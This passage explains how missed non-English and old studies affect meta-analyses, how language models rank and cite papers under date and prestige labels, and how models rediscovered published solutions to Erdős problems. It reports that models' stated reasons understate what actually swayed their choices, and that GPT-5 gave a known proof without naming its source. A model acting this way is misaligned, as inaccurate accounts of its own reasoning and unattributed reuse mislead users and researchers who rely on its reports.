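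Medical researchers had worried about this for much longer. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, matched 40 pairs of trial reports, one in German and one in English, with the same first author and published at about the same time. The main result was statistically significant in 62% of the English reports but only 35% of the German ones, although the trials were of similar quality. The reported odds ratio of 3.75 implies that in 15 pairs only the English report was significant, and in four pairs only the German one was.

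If researchers publish positive results in English journals and negative ones in local journals, a review limited to English will exaggerate how well treatments work. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues tested this in *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, using 59 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews that had accepted studies in any language. They removed every study whose only or main report was not in English and recalculated the main results. Of the 40 outcomes affected, two changed in statistical significance. The researchers who wrote those reviews said they would have drawn the same conclusion with less certainty.

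Other tests gave similar results. *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) combined five of them and found that leaving out non-English studies changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%). Usually a significant result became non-significant, but the review's conclusion stayed the same.

One reason is that there were few non-English studies to remove. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues took out 31 of 1,281 studies, or 2.4%, and most of those were small. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* describes a set of 129 child-health meta-analyses in which 4.4% of the studies were not in English. The share is much higher in conservation. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) found that 35.6% of 75,513 conservation documents from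 2014 were not in English. Another reason is that medical trials all study humans, so a German trial of a drug is more likely to repeat a Canadian one than a Japanese study of frogs is to repeat an English study of birds.

These tests can remove only the studies that a review found. If a Cochrane team never searched a Chinese database, removing the non-English studies from its review can't show what that database would have added.

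*The inclusion of reports of randomised trials* (2003) found that leaving out non-English studies caused no bias in reviews of conventional medicine, but substantial bias in reviews of complementary medicine, where it made treatments look less effective. This is the reverse of what Egger and colleagues' result would predict. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* also found effects about 0.3 standard deviations larger on average in non-English studies, though the difference could have been due to chance. You therefore can't correct an English-only result by assuming it is too optimistic.

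Treatments that researchers study mainly in one country are another exception. Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, examined 70 reports by Germany's agency for assessing treatments. Leaving out the non-English studies would have changed the conclusions for 13 outcomes across four reports. For 12 of those outcomes, no usable data would have remained.

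The thirteenth concerned a motorized device that moves a patient's shoulder after surgery. Two trials had measured pain, one published in English and one in German, and their results were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Without the German trial, the English one gave a "hint of a benefit". By contrast, the pooled result for laser surgery for enlarged prostates was not significant with or without a Chinese trial that carried 16.1% of the weight.

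Of the ten studies that changed a conclusion, seven were in Chinese and three in German. The agency had rated all ten at high risk of bias, so the evidence an English-only search would have missed was weak. The agency has limited its searches to English and German since September 2018.

### Pooling five studies by hand

A missing study can matter a lot or hardly at all, and a small invented example shows why. Five English-language trials measure how many points a drug takes off a pain score. Inverse-variance weighting gives each result a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures the result's uncertainty.

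| English trial | Points | Standard error | Weight | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 4.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| E | 3.0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | 3.60 |

The pooled estimate is 3.60/2.00, or 1.8 points. Its standard error is 1/√2.00, or 0.71, so the 95% confidence interval is 1.8 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or 0.41 to 3.19. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant.

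Suppose the search missed two trials in other languages that found 0.5 and −0.5 points. If both were small, with standard errors of 4, each would have a weight of only 0.0625, compared with 1 if both were as large as trial A. The last row of the next table shows two large trials that found 1.3 and 2.3 points instead.

| Trials added | Their share of the total weight | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
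|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.80 | 0.41 to 3.19 |
| Two small, averaging 0 | 6% | 1.69 | 0.35 to 3.04 |
| Two large, averaging 0 | 50% | 0.90 | −0.08 to 1.88 |
| Two large, averaging 1.8 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.82 to 2.78 |

Including small non-English trials barely changes the result. Large ones halve the estimate and make it non-significant, but only if their average effect differs from that of the English trials.

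As in the earlier symptom-score example, the estimate moves by the missing studies' share of the total weight, *s*, times the difference between the two averages, so it barely moves if either is small. If the English studies average *E* and the missing ones average *M*, the average of all the studies is

(1 − *s*) × *E* + *s* × *M*

Adding the missing studies would reverse the direction of the result only if their average effect were in the opposite direction and more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times as large as the English average.

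The share of evidence left out explains much of the contrast between the two fields. If the 2.4% of studies that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues removed had carried 2.4% of the weight in a typical review, their average effect would have had to be about 40 times as large as the English one, and in the opposite direction, to cancel it. In the rice-field analysis, 81% of the results came from papers in Japanese, so an opposite effect about a quarter as large (11/47, or 0.23) was enough.

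Statistical significance is more fragile. If the missing studies show no effect on average, adding them multiplies the estimate by 1 − *s* and its standard error by √(1 − *s*), so the ratio of estimate to standard error is multiplied by √(1 − *s*). In the example, this ratio starts at 2.55, and the missing trials would need 41% of the total weight to bring it below the usual threshold of 1.96. If it had started at 2.0, they would need only 4%.

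The weights also depend on the method. Many reviewers assume that the true effect varies from study to study, and add this variation to each study's uncertainty before calculating its weight. If the true effects in the example had a standard deviation of 2 points, the two small trials' share of the total weight would rise from 6% to 12.5%. Small non-English studies therefore matter more when a review combines varied studies, as reviews in ecology usually do.

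### Omissions that nobody announces

Human reviewers who deliberately exclude studies in other languages normally say so. Jackson and Kuriyama checked 250 systematic reviews and found that 84 (34%) explicitly restricted language. Readers who see such a restriction can judge whether the missing studies are likely to matter, which is more likely for a topic like rice fields in Japan than for a common drug. When an assistant's software ranks a Japanese paper too low to be read, the assistant doesn't tell the reader that the paper was left out.

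People also miss studies without knowing it. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that the human meta-analyses it audited missed, on average, at least 10% of the studies they should have included. They also missed 16% of the relevant results in the studies they did include.

The reassuring medical findings apply to an assistant only if it misses few studies besides the non-English ones. The experimenters removed a few non-English studies and kept all the English ones. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues removed 2.4% of the studies, while Elicit missed 64% in Lau and Golder's test. If the missing studies have average weights, *s* is 0.64, so even a modest difference between the found and missing studies could produce a large error.

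*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) is a better guide to the effect of larger losses of studies. It recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses after removing different groups of studies, including older ones.

| Studies kept | Share of studies lost | Pooled effect changed by less than 5% | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|
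| Those in PubMed | 11% | 81% of meta-analyses | 4% |
| From the last 20 years | 23% | 71% | 11% |
| From the last 10 years | 54% | 39% | 30% |

Marshall and colleagues found no evidence that any of these methods consistently pushed results in one direction. Someone relying on a single review could still be misled, because errors that cancel out across 2,512 meta-analyses can be large in one of them. The typical meta-analysis had only four studies, so losing one or two could easily affect its result.

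Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing an AI system directly. In *AutoSynthesis*, they built a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis by itself. They asked it whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, mostly written by humans, and compared its answer with a human team's in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025).

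AutoSynthesis included five of the human team's seven studies. Its search missed one, and it couldn't get the full text of the other. It also added three studies, one of which was irrelevant. The human team found an advantage for the models of about 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.10, so there was no clear difference. AutoSynthesis found a statistically significant advantage of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23.

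Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as close agreement because the gap of 0.12 is within a tolerance of 0.20 used in earlier research. But that tolerance is ten times the human team's estimate. A reader checking whether language models are more persuasive would have found no clear difference in one review and a slight advantage for the models in the other.

The two missing studies probably don't explain most of the gap. If every study had equal weight, these two would make up a fifth of the total after being added to AutoSynthesis's eight. They would have to average about −0.47, a large advantage for the messages not written by models, to bring the overall average down from 0.14 to 0.02. The three added studies and differences in the numbers taken from the shared studies are more likely causes.

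*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how another system, otto-SR, repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. After people checked its work, two reviews had newly significant results and one had lost significance. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original searches, rather than missed by the reviewers.

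Neither test separated studies by language, and there seems to be no published measurement of how a pooled result changes when an assistant misses non-English studies. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by running an assistant on the rice-field question, pooling the studies it finds, then adding the Japanese ones it missed and recalculating the average.

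## Choosing among papers already found: date labels and shared preferences

An assistant can find a study, open it and still leave it out. In the Spanish plume study, three tools had PDFs of the same 102 articles, yet Codex tended to choose older ones and Claude Code newer ones. The dates themselves may not explain this difference, because old and new articles also differ in subject, style and length. To isolate the effect of the date, an experimenter has to change only the date label on the same text.

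Suppose an assistant retrieves 100 records, reads the first 20 and cites ten. Ranking bias occurs if it ranks a relevant study 35th because the study is old, so the model that writes the answer never receives it. Selection bias occurs if the study ranks 12th and the model reads it but doesn't cite it because of its age. (Statisticians use the same term for a different problem, a sample that doesn't represent its population.) A user can get around ranking bias, but not selection bias, by having the assistant read further down the list.

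### False dates on search results

Fang and colleagues tested for ranking bias with two public collections of general search passages, not scientific papers. For each of 129 questions, a keyword search supplied 100 passages, and a language model sorted them by relevance. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage and had the same model sort the list again. The dates rose by one year per passage, from 1926 for the first in the list to 2025 for the last. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

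In whole-list ranking, a model sees many passages at once and returns them in order. The models ranked the 100 passages in overlapping groups of ten. In pairwise ranking, a model sees two passages and picks the more relevant one. For the pairwise test, Fang and colleagues used passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked the model to choose again.

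They ran the whole-list test on seven models and the pairwise test on four. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Top ten became newer by (first collection) | Top ten became newer by (second collection) | Pairwise choices that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 1.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | not tested |
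| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 3.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25.2% |

The shifts in years depend on how far apart the invented dates were. Adjacent places in the list were one year apart, so a complete reversal would have made the top ten 90 years newer, and a random shuffle would have made it about 45 years newer on average. The largest shift, 4.8 years, is small compared with either. If the dates had been a month apart, the same changes in order would have produced a shift of 4.8 months.

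Passages moved an average of 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and collection. But every model moved at least one passage by more than 60 places (GPT-3.5 Turbo moved one by 95), which can affect whether an assistant reads the passage.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with dates. Fang and colleagues don't report sorting the list a second time without dates, and a second sort alone could change the order because each group of ten would contain different passages. The passages in the top ten started with the oldest dates, so any passage that moved in, for whatever reason, made the top ten look newer. The same problem affects their finding that the bottom of the list became older. Many of the dates must also have clashed with the text, and a model might reasonably rank a passage about smartphones lower if it was dated 1950.

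The pairwise test has fewer of these problems because the experimenters kept the two passages in the same order and used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. Still, two equally relevant passages are often close to a tie, and adding any text could change which one the model picks. Another run with the newer date on the original winner would show how many choices flip just because text was added.

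All four models reversed their preferences least often when both passages were irrelevant. Llama 3 70B reversed its preference on 11.3% of those pairs and on 29.6% of the pairs that judges had rated highly relevant. The date therefore had more influence on choices among the passages a user would most want to see.

Larger models were generally less affected than smaller ones from the same company, but Qwen2.5 7B flipped less often than Llama 3 70B, which is ten times as big. All seven models are now old, and today's leading models might be less sensitive to dates.

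Preferring recent text is also right for some questions. Someone who asks which treatment doctors currently recommend should get the newest guideline. But a report from 1959 is as good as one from 1979 for someone who asks whether hexamethonium has ever damaged a patient's lungs. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of question, so some of the flips may have been sensible.

### Thirty papers, ten citations

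Alemohammad and colleagues tested how eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose which papers to cite. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt contained the titles and abstracts of 30 of these papers, drawn at random, with invented authors, randomly assigned years, and no journal names or citation counts. The model had to write a short review or argue a position, citing at most ten of the 30. Each model did this 120 times, so each paper came up about 30 times per model.

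In a trial without the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism.

With the limit, the most cited tenth of the papers (12 of the 120) received between 23.3% and 30.2% of a model's citations. Random choice would have given them 15.6%. You might expect 10%, but the top tenth consists of whichever papers did best, and some papers do well by luck. Ten citations in each of 120 answers make 1,200 in total, or an average of ten per paper. If a model chose at random, the standard deviation would be

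√(120 × 1/12 × 11/12) ≈ 3

and the 12 luckiest papers would average about 15 or 16 citations each. The researchers got their exact figure by redrawing every answer's citations at random 150 times.

The table gives the models from each company that concentrated their citations the most and the least.

| Model | Citations going to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
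| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is very high for this design. Twelve papers that each appeared 30 times could collect at most 360 of the 1,200 citations, or 30%. Because the draw was random, some papers appeared more often, which is how the model could slightly exceed 30%. It must still have cited its twelve most-cited papers most of the times they appeared.

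The more worrying result for evidence synthesis is that some papers were never cited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not cite 20 of the 120 papers in any of its 120 answers. If it had chosen at random, the probability of a given paper never being cited would have been (11/12)¹²⁰, or about 1 in 34,000.

### Why a second model doesn't help much

The models tended to cite the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how often each model cited a given paper when shown it, and found an average correlation of 0.65 between models. After a correction for noise, correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies.

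Shared preferences limit what a user gains by asking several models. All eleven models passed over the same paper in 19% of its appearances. If they had chosen independently, with each citing a third of the papers it saw, the figure would have been (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%.

Someone who combined all eleven reference lists would therefore get about 24 of the 30 papers. That is a big improvement on ten, but a single model without the limit cited about as many. A user who wants wide coverage could ask one model for every relevant paper instead of the best ten.

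Switching between models does even less. The researchers calculated how many more references any two reviews would share than chance predicts if a different one of the eleven models wrote each review. About 72% of this excess remained. The best possible weighting of models left 55%, mostly by dropping those with the strongest preferences. Using only the least concentrated model left 60%.

### What the models prefer, and whether experts agree

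When the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different invented author, year and place in the list, GPT-5 mini's preference followed the text. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed its choices, so it was not just recognizing familiar phrases, though it could still have recognized a famous idea.

The models tended to favour papers on the core methods and theory of distillation over papers that applied it to something else. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was one of their favourites, while a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions did badly. This may simply be good judgement, because every prompt had the same general topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", and a core method is more useful in a short review of that topic than one application. The experiment has no independent measure of which papers deserved a citation.

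Alemohammad and colleagues therefore gave 53 of the 120 prompts to eight researchers who knew the subject. The experts' top tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice. This baseline is higher because luck matters more with fewer prompts. The models' figures on the same prompts ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The models wrote reviews while the experts only picked papers, but the models concentrated their citations just as much when they only listed papers. An expert's list shared about three papers with a leading model's list, as expected by chance.

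The comparison with human experts is weak because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The result mostly describes that person, and the other seven did too few to show much. That expert also had to read 1,230 titles and abstracts, many of them repeats. If the expert got tired and began choosing almost arbitrarily, the results would look the same as those of a careful reader with no fixed favourites. The researchers estimate that any preference the experts shared was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but this can't rule out fatigue. A better comparison would have several experts each complete the same moderate number of prompts.

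### What this means for old and foreign studies

The experiment can't show whether models neglect old or non-English studies, because it didn't include any. All 120 papers were in English and came out between 2015 and 2022. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, so obscure papers were left out too.

The random years allow a small test of date labels. For GPT-5 mini, changing a paper's year from 2017 to 2022 shifted the model's preference by about a third of a standard deviation, and year labels explained under 2% of the differences between papers. The invented surnames had a larger effect than the years. Alemohammad and colleagues don't say whether newer labels helped or hurt, and a five-year range is little evidence of how a model would treat a paper labelled 1959.

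The shared preference could still affect old and foreign studies indirectly. If models favour central, general papers in other subjects too, they may pass over local case studies in any language. Many of the Japanese papers on abandoned rice fields are local case studies. Indexing and translating them would not be enough to get them cited if the model then chose only the ten most general papers it read.

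Real search results also include information that this experiment hid. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how much that information matters. They asked eight models 250 computer science questions and had them recommend one of ten papers for each. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, year, publication venue and citation count, along with its authors' institutions and citation records. The researchers then swapped the signs of prestige between prominent and obscure papers and asked again.

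The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, since a model can answer the same prompt differently when asked again. The totals are better evidence because this random variation affects both versions equally. The most prominent papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own details and 32.5% when shown with the details of obscure papers.

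An old paper, or one from a small regional journal, could easily be passed over in this way. In a pilot with three small models, the place of publication influenced the models' choices more than the citation count or the authors' records did. But Jinadu and colleagues did not vary the year, and all the papers they used were from 2018 or later.

Telling a model to ignore prestige helps only partly. The strictest instruction cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. It cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced it. A milder instruction slightly increased the changes in the three leading models. Removing journal names and citation counts before the model chooses is probably safer than asking it to disregard them.

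### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested models directly by showing them the same scientific abstracts under different years and in different languages, but researchers have already tried most of the methods this would need. Fang and colleagues changed only the date, and Ki and colleagues changed only the language, but neither group used scientific papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four models fixed lists of scientific references to choose from and compared how often they picked papers by men and by women.

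It could borrow the design of Alemohammad and colleagues. An experimenter would choose 120 abstracts whose content gives no clue to their date, and have translators produce a Spanish or Chinese version of each. Every time an abstract appears in a prompt, a computer would randomly label it 1965 or 2025 and show it in English or in translation. The main result would be a ratio like the recall ratio:

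selection ratio = share cited when labelled 1965 / share cited when labelled 2025

A separate ratio would measure the effect of language. The same data would show whether a paper that is both old and non-English is even less likely to be chosen than the separate effects of age and language would suggest.

This test would need only 120 prompts of 30 abstracts each, for a total of 3,600 records, half of them with the old date. If a model cites a third of the records, the margin of error on the difference in citation rates between old and new is about three percentage points, ignoring the dependence between choices within a prompt. A model that cited 36% of the "new" papers and 30% of the "old" ones would clearly fail.

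The questions should include some where newer evidence is better and some where age shouldn't matter, since only the second kind can show an unjustified bias. Experts should answer the same prompts, splitting the work evenly.

Date labels alone can't reproduce everything that makes an old paper easy to pass over. Real abstracts from the 1960s use outdated terms, so another version of the test could show each abstract in both its original wording and a modern paraphrase. Many records from that period have no abstract, so the experimenter could also show some papers by title only.

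## Erdős problems: models that found forgotten solutions

When assistants try to match a finished human review, they usually miss some of its papers. The best examples of assistants finding work that people had overlooked come from mathematics. In October 2025, two mathematicians used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that a specialist website still listed as open. At least two of the solutions were more than forty years old, and one was a side comment that even a published review of the paper had missed.

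The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems throughout them and in his letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) explain that calling an Erdős problem "open" meant roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had worked on problem #490 and recommended it to friends before he came across a 1976 paper that solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", could describe hundreds of others.

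Problem #339 was the first success. Suppose every large enough whole number is a sum of at most *r* members of some set. Must a fixed share of all whole numbers be sums of exactly *r* different members? The question comes from a 100-page paper of problems that has about 700 citations, so checking each citing paper by hand would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

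Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 about every open problem on the site. They gave it a link or a screenshot and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. They found solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results.

### A literature search announced as a breakthrough

The first public report, by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" #339 by finding a solution from twenty years earlier. Sellke next reported the ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

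The Decoder reported that many readers took this to mean GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Bloom objected publicly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes his explanation that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with the solution. Weil deleted the post. OpenAI's written account, published in November, lists the ten finds as previously published solutions.

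### Pommerenke's five-pointed star

Problem #1043 is about polynomials, such as *z*² − 1, in which the highest power of *z* has a coefficient of 1. Here *z* is a complex number, which corresponds to a point in the plane. The points where the polynomial's value has size at most 1 form a region, which casts a shadow on any straight line. Erdős and his co-authors asked in 1958 whether there is always some line on which the shadow is at most 2 long.

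For the polynomial *z*, the region is a disc of radius 1, and every shadow is exactly 2 long. For *z*² − 1, the region is a figure eight lying on its side, about 2.83 wide and 1 high, so the shadow on a vertical line is only 1 long. Both examples suggest that the answer is yes.

The German mathematician Pommerenke showed that it is no. He started from a star with five equal arms. If each arm is about 1.3195 long, the star's narrowest shadow is

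1.3195 × (1 + cos 36°) ≈ 2.387

A theorem of his then gives a polynomial whose region is so close to this star that every shadow is longer than 2.386.

People had good reasons to miss this. Pommerenke's 1961 paper, in English, solves several of the sixteen problems in the 1958 paper, but deals with this one in a brief comment between two theorems. Its review in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematics reviews, doesn't mention the solution. The comment also leaves out most of the argument and refers to the "5-Stern" (German for five-pointed star) on page 73 of a 1959 Pommerenke paper in German, which contains the main work.

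In the comment, Pommerenke writes *b* for the length of the shortest shadow, says that the star leads to a region with *b* > 2.386, and points to the 1958 problem list. He doesn't repeat the question or say that he has answered it, so a reader has to notice that a shortest shadow above 2 settles it. GPT-5 made that connection, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

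This is excellent evidence that a model can read and use an old German paper, but weaker evidence that it can find one, because the English paper cited the German one by page number.

Problem #515 shows more clearly how a model can match two descriptions of the same mathematics. Erdős asked whether, for a certain kind of function *f*, there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. The solution is in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. It studies integrals of e^(−*F*), where *F* belongs to a broad class called subharmonic functions. If you set *F* = λ log |*f*|, then

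e^(−*F*) = |*f*|^(−λ)

so the problem is a special case of the paper's result. A search for the words of the problem would probably not have found the paper, and a search engine can't easily look for an integral. There was also a technical trap, because log |*f*| goes to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero and not every definition of "subharmonic" allows that. GPT-5 pointed out the passages showing that the paper's definition does. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

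These finds suggest that models can retrieve little-known papers as well as famous ones. Solutions to obscure Erdős problems rarely get much attention, and Scientific American notes that mathematicians often don't think them worth submitting to a journal or citing.

### New proofs of old results

Finding old solutions and producing new ones soon became hard to tell apart. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem #333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, and said he had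 now made this mistake twice.

A different AI system had already found the 1977 paper. Earlier that December, Google DeepMind had run a mathematics agent based on its Gemini model on the 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 63 of its answers were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. For five of the 13, the agent had found a published solution. It had worked out the other eight itself, but people later found earlier solutions to three.

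Feng and colleagues spent more time and effort checking for earlier solutions, and checking whether each answer addressed the intended problem, than on any other step. Nine answers looked new at one point, but further checking reduced the number to five. They call even this an upper limit, because they think it very plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they were too minor. *Quanta Magazine* later reported four new solutions and nine old ones.

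Their account lists 16 problems that AI systems had fully or partly solved by late January 2026, one of them with more human help. At least six of these solutions were already in the literature. The earlier sources for four of them are known in some detail.

| Problem | AI system that solved it again | Earlier source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| #281 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Paper by Davenport and Erdős, combined with a theorem by Rogers | 1936 and 1966 |
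| #333 | GPT-5.2 | Paper by Erdős | 1977 |
| #397 | Gemini agent, then GPT-5.2 Pro | Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2012 |
| #1089 | Gemini agent | Offhand remark in a paper on another question | 1981 |

Feng and colleagues report that the agent solved Erdős problem #1089 without the 1981 remark and that people found the remark afterwards. This case therefore shows a model missing an old source, although *Scientific American* credits Gemini with finding it.

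Erdős posed Problem #281 in 1980, apparently without noticing that it followed from a theorem by Rogers and a paper he had co-written in 1936. Rogers never published his theorem. It seems to have appeared in print only on three pages of a 1966 textbook, credited to a private communication. The text doesn't appear to be online, so it may have been out of reach. The mathematician Terence Tao had called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. He also judged the proof "rather different" from earlier ones.

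A model can also repeat a proof from its training text without identifying its source. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes a warning from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several wrong attempts, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower limit. They later learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. When they asked about the question in a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. Anyone who gets a proof from a model should therefore ask in a new session whether the result is known.

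Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They checked the agent's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions, but the logs can't rule out that the model had absorbed a solution in training.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. So far, nobody seems to have reported that any of the 372 results was already known.

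OpenAI also doesn't seem to have said how it checked for earlier solutions. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This confirms that a proof is correct but not that the result is new, so a correct proof of a result from 1961 would also pass. Outsiders can't check the reasoning logs as DeepMind did, because OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

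The risk is probably low for the most famous problems, because specialists have watched them for decades and would likely know of a solution. It is higher for obscure ones. The Erdős problems that AI has solved include both kinds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of them had been forgotten until Bloom's website revived interest in them. But three, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers.

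Using earlier ideas without credit is a more common complaint than repeating an entire result. In August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten other results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of them relied on ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 without properly citing them. OpenAI changed its announcement. These papers were recent and their authors were still working, so poor attribution isn't limited to old work. Reusing earlier work doesn't always cause offence. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in two of the October solutions and called them "deeply creative".

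### Ten finds out of how many?

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely say how many problems a model tried and failed to solve. By contrast, Sawhney and Sellke's literature search covered every open problem on the site, but the number of those problems that had a published solution to find is unknown. GPT-5's recall was 83% if there were 12 and 10% if there were 100.

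Later discoveries put an upper limit on GPT-5's recall. Two months later, DeepMind's project turned up eight old solutions, six of them to problems numbered below #1079, the highest number among GPT-5's finds. Those six problems were therefore probably on the site when GPT-5 searched. So were #281 and #1026, whose AI solutions also turned out to be old. GPT-5 thus found ten of at least 18 solutions, a recall of at most 56%. The count of 18 excludes #707, which an example from 1947 disproves, because Feng and colleagues say that AI played no part in finding that example.

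People had found none of the 18, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 searches better than they do, because the list included only problems for which people had found no solution. When someone found one, Bloom marked the problem solved. By October 2025, about 410 problems had come off the list without GPT-5's help, so its ten finds added about 2%. Like Elicit's extra studies in Lau and Golder's test, these finds supplement human searching but don't show that a model could replace it.

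The missing denominator also has practical consequences. Bloom, Tao and others have begun to record failed AI searches on the site, and Sawhney and Sellke describe such a record as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. How much it is worth depends on recall. If a share *p* of open problems have a forgotten solution, and a search finds a share *r* of those solutions, then the chance that a solution exists after a failed search is

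*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. A failed search lowers the chance to 1.1% if recall is 90%, to 5.3% if recall is 50%, and only to 8.2% if recall is 20%.

Researchers could measure recall on problems that people have already solved by hiding the solutions to several hundred of them, blocking Bloom's site and any copies of it, and asking a model to find the papers. Grouping the papers by date and language would then show recall for old and non-English work. This test would probably overstate recall, because the solutions that people found are likely to be easier to find, and a model may have seen the website in training. Researchers could also have two models search the same list independently and measure how much their finds overlap. DeepMind's run can't be compared with GPT-5's in this way, because Bloom had already taken GPT-5's finds off the open list.

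### What mathematics makes easier

The list of Erdős problems already contained more than a thousand questions, most of them precise enough for a model to check whether a theorem answered them. Few other fields have such a list, and their questions are often less precise, so two accurate papers on abandoned rice fields can give opposite answers. Mathematical questions can be imprecise too. Of the DeepMind agent's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended.

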